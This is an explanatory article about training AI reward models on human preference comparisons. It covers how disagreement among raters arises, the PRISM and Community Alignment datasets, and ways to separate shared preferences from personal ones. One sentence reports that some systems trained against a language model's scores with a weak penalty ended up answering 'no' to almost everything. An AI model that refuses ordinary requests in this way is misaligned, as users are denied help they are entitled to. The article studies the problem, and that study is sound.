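# Building a shared AI reward from the parts of human preferences that people have in common

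## Reward signals, human ratings and the problem of disagreement

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare a system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. The developers fit a scoring rule to those judgements, then adjust the system until its outputs score well. This usually produces one scoring rule for everybody, although the people judging often disagreed. One response is to separate what people's preferences have in common from what is personal to each person, and to reward the system only for the common part.

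The reward signal is the numerical score an AI system receives in training for how good its behaviour was. A chess program is easy to score because the rules determine who won. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online book on the subject, gives an example that no rule can score. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer. It depends on which one a reader likes, so developers ask readers which they prefer.

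### From comparisons to a reward

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in two steps. First, developers collect comparisons from many raters (a rater is anyone whose comparisons or scores are used in training or selecting AI outputs). They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in text and outputs a number predicting how well people would like it. In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

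No human needs to look at the answers in that second step, so any mistake in the reward carries over into the system. To limit this, developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when another language model supplied the scores and the penalty was low, some of their systems ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

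To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so a rater should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it, and the scale has no natural zero.

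During training, the developers know which answer the rater picked and look for rewards that make that choice likely under the formula. For each pair, they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. An optimiser then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

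### One reward for everybody

The standard loss, as given in *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), contains the prompt, the two answers and the judgement, but no term for who made the judgement. Developers therefore fit a pooled reward, which is a single reward fitted to all raters' judgements together, ignoring who gave which. Each rater u could have their own reward function r_u, but the pooled fit assumes that all of these are the same function r. Under that assumption, when two raters disagree about a pair of answers, the difference is due to chance, as when two tosses of the same weighted coin land differently.

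If 100 raters each compare A and B once, and 70 choose A and 30 choose B, the maximum-likelihood fit gives A a higher reward than B by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Two very different populations could produce these choices. In one, everyone slightly prefers A and would choose it seven times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the other, 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B. The reward gap is the same in both cases, and a system trained hard to maximize the reward will produce A nearly every time. This suits everyone a little in the first population, but in the second it nearly always gives the same 30 people the option they don't want.

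Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make the same complaint in general form: a reward model with a single output cannot distinguish the values that a population shares from those that vary among individuals. They also point out that pooling counts comparisons and not people, so a rater who supplied 200 of them carries ten times the weight of one who supplied 20. (The pooled reward can also miss what would be best for people on average, which is a separate failure.)

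There is some direct evidence that pooled reward models do worse where people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and had three annotators estimate, for each pair, how ten people would split between the answers. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompt had one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 on the 106 whose prompt allowed several, such as the best season of the year. The sample is small and the benchmark is three people's guesses about other people, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate. But a lower correlation on prompts with several acceptable answers is what one would expect from a reward model fitted mostly to one judgement per pair.

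### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is plain error, as when a rater misreads the instructions, clicks the wrong button or hurries. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) use "error" only for labels assigned for an invalid reason, and note that better training and clearer interfaces can reduce it. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months and reached a weighted kappa of only 0.54 against the earlier scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the changes were to a neighbouring score. These changes may not be errors, because the researchers attribute them to the rater becoming more critical with practice.

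Raters also disagree when they interpret the task differently. If a user asks for an explanation of how vaccines work, one rater may picture a curious child and another a nursing student, and each will pick the answer that suits that reader. They might agree if they knew who was asking. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of rater disagreement by hand, and one of its categories covers answers that cater to users with different backgrounds and goals. Its other categories include formatting, personal taste and refusals to answer.

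Some raters understand the task the same way but want different things. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Neither group is mistaken, and a clearer instruction would not make them agree.

Each source of disagreement has its own remedy. More data averages out error if the errors are random, and a clearer question removes differences in interpretation. Only differences in values require a choice about whose preferences the reward should follow. The three look the same in a record of raters' choices, and more than one can affect the same choice. A rater who prefers a refusal may have read the request as dangerous, or may believe that a chatbot should not help with such requests even when the user means no harm. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers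 model disagreement, notes that people of different backgrounds may interpret ambiguous language in systematically different ways. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn.

Error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements between raters. Xu and colleagues, drawing on the analysis behind *Diverging Preferences*, report that raters disagree on over 30% of the examples in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. On these figures, raters disagree on more than one example in five for reasons other than pure error.

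How much raters agree depends on the task. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, raters agreed on which of two responses was better 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. The raw percentage can mislead, however. Raters also judged whether each response left out something it should have included, and they agreed on 75.8% of these labels. But they flagged an omission in only 16.5% of responses, and two people who each flagged 16.5% at random would agree about 72% of the time. The kappa for this label is therefore only 0.12.

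Much of the older data cannot provide such a figure. HH, an early public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, but by Zhang and colleagues' count each prompt has one rater, so the data does not directly show disagreement between people.

### Two datasets that keep the raters apart

Research on shared and personal preferences needs data that records who judged what. Two public datasets carry much of this work.

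| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | Born in 75 countries, all English-speaking | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Task on the first turn | Score up to four answers on a slider | Pick one of four answers |
| Comparisons in total | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | One | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |

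Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through an online platform for paid research and collected the data in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and then held up to six conversations with chatbots, drawn from 21 language models. Participants were asked to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. For each opening message, the participant saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the participant the number. Researchers who want pairwise comparisons have to derive them from these scores.

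Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM has no simple disagreement rate, but other results suggest how much they disagreed. In the US sample, the model that people chose most often as their favourite won only 45% of the time against three others drawn at random. Even when several people asked nearly the same question (seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists), their preferences differed. In the survey, participants largely agreed that it was important for an AI model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and little spread. They disagreed more about whether it should reflect their own values, with scores that averaged 54 and spread widely across the scale.

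Community Alignment, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, comes from 3,603 paid raters whom a data-labelling firm hired in five countries during 2025. Eldagla and colleagues describe it as a study of 15,000 participants, but those people answered a separate survey, which covered the same countries and appears in the same paper. The raters were told to go by their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Some prompts were fixed in advance, which allowed many people to judge the same answers, and the raters wrote the rest. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed quality checks, so the data should contain less plain error than most. The pool is still lopsided, since 69% of the Indian raters were men and everyone needed some English.

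In the survey, the polling firm YouGov showed each of 3,000 adults per country 20 everyday prompts, with four possible answers to each prompt. One was the default answer of a Llama model from Meta, and the researchers chose the other three to express contrasting values. Respondents picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. On the value dimensions that the researchers measured, people varied a great deal within each country, but the countries were rather similar, so sorting raters by nationality would miss most of this disagreement.

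Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers shown to raters limit how much disagreement can be observed. They took PRISM's prompts and had a language model play a rater who always picks the more traditional answer, then trained chatbots on the resulting choices. With PRISM's original answers, one such chatbot was more traditional than its starting version in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When they replaced the answers with a set written to express diverse values, the figure rose to 81%. The same language model did the labelling and the grading, so this is a test of the data and not of real people. The simulated rater had the same preference both times, but the original answers were too similar to reveal it, which is why Community Alignment uses deliberately varied answers. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence of shared values if the answers they would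 have disagreed about were never shown to them.

### Rewarding what people share

The proposal is to reward the system only for satisfying the shared component of people's preferences, rather than treating the pooled reward as everyone's. The shared component is the part that is the same from person to person, under some stated way of comparing their preferences. The rest of each person's preferences is their personal component.

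Whether a shared reward is a good idea depends on three questions. The first is how to find the shared part of people's preferences, which nobody observes directly but which several statistical methods are meant to separate from the rest. The second is which shared preferences should count, since a preference can be common and still be a poor guide. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this does harm. If enough people want this, the preference will look shared. The third is what a shared reward leaves out. For the grieving user who hoped for words of faith, a reply containing them is a personal good, something valuable to a particular person that others do not value. A reward built only from what everyone shares may give the system no incentive to offer it.

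## What it means for part of a preference to be shared

Any method for finding the shared part of people's preferences needs a definition to work from. The usual one starts with utility functions. A utility function gives each option a number for how much a person values it, so a rater's own reward function is a utility function over chatbot answers. Write person i's utility for option x as

u_i(x) = c(x) + d_i(x)

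Here c is the shared component, which is the same for everyone, and d_i is the personal component, which can differ from person to person.

The equation alone places no limits on c. For example, c(x) could be the number of words in answer x, and d_i(x) could be whatever remains of u_i(x) after subtracting c(x). The equation would then hold for everybody, even if nobody cared about word counts. A meaningful split needs a rule for choosing c. Choosing that rule means deciding whose preferences to compare, how to put their numbers on one scale, and whether "the same preference" means agreeing about options, about the features of options, or about the reasons behind both.

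### Splitting two people's preferences

Suppose Ana and Ben each value three options, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared component c | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ana's personal component | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben's personal component | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In this table, the two personal components must be exact opposites, so Ana's is d and Ben's is −d. Their numbers are then c + d and c − d, which add up to 2c, so c must be the average of their numbers and d must be half the difference. Ana and Ben both prefer X and Y to Z, and this shared preference ends up in c. Their disagreement over X and Y is entirely in d.

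*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses this split to divide any two-player game into a part where the players form a team and a part where one player's gain is the other's loss. In its example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and if they choose the same place they divide the customers equally. When the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The shared component is then $340, and the personal components are +$260 for the first vendor and −$260 for the second. The other three arrangements have smaller shared components of $80, $200 and $220, so a team would choose this one.

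*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), a longer paper by the same authors, notes that the split works for any number of players. The personal components add up to zero, and the shared component is the average over everyone, so the shared component depends on who is in the population. If Carla joins Ana and Ben and values the options at 0, 0 and 6, the shared component changes from 4, 4, 0 to about 2.7, 2.7, 2.

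Another reasonable rule, besides the average, is to let c(x) be the lowest value that anyone gives to x, so that everyone values x at least that much. For Ana and Ben this gives 2, 2, 0, which leaves Ana a personal component of 4, 0, 0 and Ben one of 0, 4, 0. This rule counts only 2 of X's value as shared, because Ben gives X only 2, whereas the average counts 4.

### Comparing strength of preference between people

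If we triple Ben's numbers, he values the options at 6, 18 and 0, and the averages become 6, 10 and 0. X and Y used to tie, but now Y is ahead. Ben's preferences need not have changed, though. He still ranks Y first and Z last, and he would make the same choices between gambles on the three options, because tripling every number keeps the gaps between the options in the same proportion.

In general, if k is the number that multiplies Ben's utilities, then

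c(X) − c(Y) = ((6 − 2) + k(2 − 6)) / 2 = 2 − 2k

X ranks first if k is below 1, and Y ranks first if k is above 1. Z ranks last for any positive k because both people rank it last. So the choice of scale cannot reverse a preference that everyone has, but it can determine the outcome of any comparison on which people disagree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three comparisons between people. A level comparison is about whether Ana is at least as well off under one option as Ben is under another. A unit comparison is about how large Ana's gain from a change is relative to Ben's. A zero comparison is about whether a person is above or below some meaningful zero, such as the line between a good outcome and a bad one. Ranking options by the average of Ana's and Ben's numbers requires only unit comparisons. Adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers raises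 every option's average by 5, so the ranking stays the same. The lowest-value rule needs level comparisons because it depends on whose number is lower.

Economists have long doubted that evidence can supply any of these. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, considers increasingly rich evidence, from people's rankings to their choices between lotteries and physical signs such as facial expressions or brain activity. He argues that even the richest evidence doesn't settle how one person's utility compares with another's, and quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who pointed out that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone being able to discover it. List still leaves room for comparison if people add an assumption, for example that some observable sign corresponds to the same utility in everybody. The comparison then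 follows from the assumption and the evidence together.

One could assume that everyone's best option is worth 1 to them and everyone's worst is worth 0. On this scale Ana's numbers are 1, 1/3, 0 and Ben's are 1/3, 1, 0, whether or not someone tripled them first, so X and Y tie again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that this scale treats a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. The scale also depends on which options are on the list. If we add an option W that Ben values at 12 on his original scale and Ana values at 0, Ben's numbers for X and Y shrink to 1/6 and 1/2. X now beats Y by 0.58 to 0.42 on average, although neither person has changed their mind about X or Y.

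The choices used to train reward models also can't show by themselves whether two people's preferences are equally strong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a common model of choice that multiplies utility by a factor β for how reliably a person picks what they value more. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in rewards multiplied by β. Only the product of β and utility affects the choices. Suppose that one rater picks answer A over answer B 73 times in 100 and another picks it 95 times. Under this formula, β times the difference in rewards is about three times as large for the second rater. That rater may care three times as much, or may care equally and have a β three times as high. The standard formula sets β to 1 for everyone, so it treats a more consistent rater as having a stronger preference.

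A rough comparison may still be enough. Y is ahead of X for every k between 2 and 5, so one could rank them knowing only that k is in that range. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops this middle position between full comparability and none, and finds that even very weak assumptions can reduce the candidates to a relatively small set.

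### Verdicts, features and reasons

People can agree on a choice but disagree about which reasons matter most. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of children who depend on the patient and the years of life the patient would gain. Suppose patient A has more children than patient B and would also gain more years. Ana cares mainly about the children and Ben mainly about the years, so both choose A. If the next pair is a parent of three and a childless patient who would gain more years, Ana will choose the parent and Ben the other patient. Their agreement on the first pair doesn't carry over to the second because they weight the features differently.

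They could also give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Ana may count heavy drinking against a patient because she thinks drinkers deserve less, while Ben may do so because he expects the new kidney to fail sooner. They will keep agreeing until a doctor tells them that the drinking will not affect the transplant, at which point Ben will drop the feature and Ana will keep it.

Agreement about which features matter can also hide disagreement about which answer is best. In *Position*, a paper on whether raters' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three might say they care only about helpfulness, and then pick three different answers.

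Sometimes people agree on only one of several comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a story by the economist Amartya Sen about two men, Lewd and Prude, and a scandalous novel. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. A dataset containing only this comparison would show perfect agreement between them, even though they disagree about whether anyone should read the book.

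The level at which people share a preference matters for AI because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. If raters agree on the training pairs but weigh the qualities of an answer differently, their agreement is a weak basis for scoring new answers. Raters who share the same weights for different reasons may still disagree about an unfamiliar kind of request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be treated as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. On this view, two people who want different answers from a chatbot could still share a standard for how a good assistant behaves.

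### Preferences that refer to the person who holds them

Immanuel Kant gave the example of King Francis I and Emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Each wanted it for himself, so their apparent agreement was a reason to go to war.

In this case, the split depends on how one describes the options. Suppose they are "Francis gets Milan" and "Charles gets Milan", and each ruler values his own success at 1 and the other's at 0. The shared component, which is the average of their utilities, is then 1/2 for both outcomes and favors neither. But if the options are "I get Milan" and "the other man gets Milan", both rulers assign them 1 and 0. The shared component is then also 1 and 0, which leaves no personal component.

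Three properties of preferences are easy to confuse. Two people's preferences have the same form if both people would express them in the same first-person words. They have the same object if the same outcome would satisfy both. If Francis and Charles each want Milan for themselves, their preferences have different objects, because Milan under Francis and Milan under Charles are different outcomes. Preferences are compatible if both people can get what they want.

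| Case | Same form | Same object | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and Charles each want Milan for himself | Yes | No | No |
| Two parents each want their own child to be healthy | Yes | No | Usually |
| Charles wants Milan for himself, and his general wants Charles to have it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two neighbours want the local river to be clean | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers call a value agent-relative if stating it in full requires referring to the person who holds it. One example is a parent's special concern for their own child, which gives that parent an aim that a stranger doesn't have. An agent-neutral value, such as the health of children in general, gives everyone the same aim. People with agent-relative values of the same form may also share an agent-neutral one. For example, two parents who each put their own child first may both want a world where parents can look after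 their children.

Suppose every rater of a chatbot wants replies in their own first language. Raters with different first languages may disagree when choosing between "a reply in Italian" and "a reply in Hindi", but they all agree if one of the options is "a reply in the user's language". Describing the option this way is useful when the chatbot answers each user separately, because every user can get what they want, but it doesn't help when the chatbot has to write one notice for everybody.

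Game theory has a more exact version of this difference between form and object. If two shops each gain 1 by advertising and lose 1 when the other advertises, their gains and losses always add up to zero. The average is therefore zero for every outcome, and the shops appear to share nothing. But the number of shops that advertise describes both shops' incentives, even though their interests are opposed, because it rises by 1 whenever a shop starts advertising, which is exactly what that shop gains. Game theorists call such a function a potential. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) uses a game that, like this one, is zero-sum and has a potential to show that the average can miss such a structure.

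### Majorities, averages and compromises

Suppose five raters score four answers. Three of them have one set of scores and two have another.

| Answer | Each of three raters | Each of two raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| R | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five raters like P best. Q has the highest average score. R is a natural compromise because nobody scores it below 5. The only thing all five agree on is putting S last.

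Under the averaging rule, the shared component is the whole last column, including the 5.8 for P, which no rater gave. Like a pooled reward, the average doesn't show whether people feel alike. For that we also need the personal components, which are +3.2 and −4.8 for P, +1.6 and −2.4 for Q, and only −0.4 and +0.6 for R. Apart from S, which everyone scores at 0, the raters agree most about R, even though its average is lower than those of P and Q. A reward that used only the averages would favour Q and not reflect this agreement.

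A compromise can also depend on bargaining power, which is not part of what people share. In the hot-dog example, the shared component of the best arrangement is $340 for each vendor. But the solution that Kalai and Kalai defend gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. The extra $100 reflects the first vendor's stronger position if the two fail to cooperate. To reach this split, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and makes a side payment of $160 to the second.

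Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the will of all, which is only the sum of what individuals privately want. He claimed that if one takes away the pluses and minuses of the private wills that cancel each other, the general will remains.

If c is the average, this is true by definition, because the personal components add up to zero in every population, even one in which people have no interests in common. Testing the claim requires a common interest that is defined without averaging. For example, a town of 100 people might consider a road that would save each person time worth 2 units. Each person owns one home, and the road would add 5 units to the value of each of the 60 homes on the west side and take 5 from each of the 40 on the east side. The average benefit is 2 + (300 − 200)/100 = 3, so a third of what looks like the general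 will is the private interest of the west side. With 90 people in the west and 10 in the east, the average would be 6, of which 4 would be private.

Private interests tend to cancel when they are independent and equally likely to point either way. If a coin toss decided whether each resident gained or lost 5, the average would typically be about 0.5 away from zero for 100 people and 0.05 for 10,000. Private interests don't cancel when people belong to blocs, and Rousseau wanted to keep factions out of the decision. They also don't cancel when everyone's interest points the same way, as it would if the whole town profited by sending its sewage to the next village. Raters are more like that town than like residents whose interests are set by coin tosses, because people with similar backgrounds often want similar things from a chatbot.

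### Whether one person's preferences are stable

So far u_i has been fixed for each person i. But if Ana chooses one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, part of the difference between her and Ben on either day comes from variation in her own answers. Suppose everyone has the same usual answer to a question but independently gives the opposite answer with probability p. Two people disagree when exactly one of them gives the opposite answer, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 6%, they disagree 11% of the time, and if p is 20%, they disagree 32% of the time. Someone who saw only one answer from each person might mistake all of this disagreement for differences in values.

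Those values of p are realistic for at least one moral task. Keswani and colleagues invited people to five online sessions, with up to three days between them. Each session had 60 choices between kidney patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent on pairs where seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

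The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then divided the 404 people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers to repeated pairs and the stability of their fitted models. Of these people, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. A person can therefore give the same answers while the weights behind them appear to shift, though some of that shift may come from fitting eight features to only 60 answers. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both.

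Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM's ratings of AI systems. They found 683 cases in which one person rated two very similar exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Most of these exchanges were similar but not identical, so some of the differences may be reasonable. But one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so the other answers on the screen may have influenced some of these scores.

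They sorted 44 exact repeats by the likely cause of the change in score. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. In all 44, the two scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions describe unstable ratings and not ratings in general.

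The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency shifts results in one direction. Part of this pattern may instead arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will be consistent almost automatically. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

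An unstable answer can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. Keswani and colleagues add that some changes are improvements. Many of their participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide to u_i. They may instead have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. We cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

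Instability can distort the shared component, c, as well as the personal ones. If each rater wavers independently, the variation mixes with the personal components and mostly averages out of c. But if a certain wording pushes every rater in the same direction, the effect stays in the average and looks like a value they all hold. Comparing raters cannot reveal this effect, because they agree. To detect it, a developer would have to ask the same people the same question in different words.

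## Separating shared from personal preferences in rating data

Asking people the same question twice also shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Psychologists who study taste have several people rate the same faces or artworks on two occasions, then divide the variation in the scores into shared taste, private taste and noise. Developers of reward models want a similar division, but their raters seldom judge the same pair of answers twice, so they use statistical models to look for consistency in each person's choices across different prompts.

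### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Write the score that person i gives to item s on occasion t as a sum:

score = overall average + a_i + b_s + g_is + e_ist

Here a_i is how generously the person scores overall, and b_s is how much people in general like the item. The term g_is is how much more or less this person likes the item than a_i and b_s would predict, and e_ist is whatever doesn't repeat from one occasion to the next. The variance of b_s measures shared taste, that of g_is measures private taste, and that of e_ist measures noise. For example, *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that if every judge rated smiling faces as more attractive, this would show up in b_s. A person's generosity matters little for reward models because it raises the scores of both answers in a pair equally.

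Ratings vary because of shared taste, private taste and noise, whose variances we call S, P and N. The correlation between two people's scores for the same items is about S/(S + P + N), because the scores have only shared taste in common. The correlation between one person's first and second scores is about (S + P)/(S + P + N), because private taste repeats as well. The difference between the two correlations is about P/(S + P + N), the share of the variance that comes from private taste.

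In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated faces on several traits in two blocks. The table gives the average correlations for two of the traits and the split they imply under the formulas above.

| Trait | Same rater, two ratings | Two different raters | Shared | Private | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.79 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37% | 25% | 38% |

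Excluding noise, about 91% of the taste in the gender ratings is shared, but only about 60% in the dominance ratings.

Ratings of facial attractiveness are split more evenly between shared and personal preferences. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that earlier researchers looked mainly at average ratings and so presented facial attractiveness as something on which people largely agree. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp then separated shared from personal preferences and found that only about half of the stable variance was shared. That proportion differed considerably with how varied the faces were. A more varied set gives people more obvious differences to agree about, so the shared percentage depends on the items as well as the people. In the paper's own study, preferences for voices were highly individual on every measure of agreement.

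People's ratings can change between sessions, so an analysis of repeated ratings should account for this. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* analyses ratings of artworks and faces from two sessions, using a statistical model with separate terms for the session and for how each person's and each item's ratings changed between sessions. Without these terms, a rater who became stricter in the second session would look noisier than they were.

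If each person rates each item only once, we can't separate private taste (g_is) from noise (e_ist), because the two terms always appear as a sum and any division of that sum fits the data equally well. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, for example, two people's beauty ratings of the same images had an average correlation of 0.40, which suggests that roughly 40% of the variation was shared. The other 60% could be private taste, noise, or any mixture of the two.

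In the same study, the average ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976. This is consistent with the 0.40, because averaging over n people keeps the shared variance and divides everything else by n. If S is 0.4 and the rest is 0.6, the averages of two groups of 60 people will correlate at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/60), or about 0.976. So if a developer fits a pooled reward to each half of the raters and gets nearly the same result, this shows that the average is stable, but the individual raters may still differ a great deal.

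### Common features and personal weights

Most personalized reward models assume that people judge answers by the same features but care about those features to different degrees:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is a list of K feature scores for that answer, and w_u is a list of K weights for user u. The dot means we multiply each feature score by its weight and add the results.

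Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 2. Ana's weights are 1 and 0.5, so A is worth 3.5 to her and B is worth 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 1.5 means she would choose A about 82% of the time. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 1, which makes A worth 1.6 and B worth 2.2, so he would choose A only about 35% of the time.

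This assumption gives researchers a substitute for repeated ratings. They fit a person's weights to some of that person's comparisons, hold out the rest, and test the weights on those. If Ana's weights predict her held-out choices better than Ben's weights do, they reflect something stable about her, since noise in one set of choices would not help to predict another. But the test can only detect tastes that the features can express.

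Bose and colleagues published one such method, LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling), in 2025. As Eldagla and colleagues describe it, LoRe uses a frozen language model to turn each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. It then learns K directions in the embedding space, and an answer's feature scores are its positions along those directions. Learning K weights per person is much easier than learning a whole direction per person, which would mean learning 4,096 numbers for the model that Eldagla and colleagues use.

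LoRe also requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. With a single direction, everyone's weight is 1, so everyone has the same reward. If Ana likes jokes and Ben dislikes them, LoRe needs one direction that rewards jokes and another that penalizes them.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but allow negative weights. They train the language model that produces the features together with the raters' weights, so the features can adapt to differences between raters. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

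They also work out how a developer should divide a budget of comparisons among raters. Suppose m raters each supply n comparisons. The main term in their bound on the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is proportional to

√((A/n + B)/m)

where A is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons and B is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the A part. If A and B are equal, 10 raters with 100 comparisons each give a gap about seven times as large as 1,000 raters with one comparison each. For estimating how well a model serves the population, one comparison per rater is best. But this is the worst possible design for telling private taste from noise, which requires several judgements from each person.

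Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each simulated rater either liked or disliked each feature. The reward model learned its own features from the raters' choices. After seeing ten comparisons from a new rater, it predicted that rater's other choices correctly about 70% of the time.

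For comparison, they took a standard reward model, trained without any record of who made each choice, and refitted only its final layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The features a model learns from pooled judgements may therefore omit the qualities on which people differ, in which case reweighting those features for each person cannot recover them.

In another test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models in place of users. They kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. They then gave their method 50 comparisons from a model not used in training. In most cases, the method matched or clearly beat the non-personal reward model. However, the filter made disagreement far more common, and neither test involved individual people.

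### Features learned without knowing who chose

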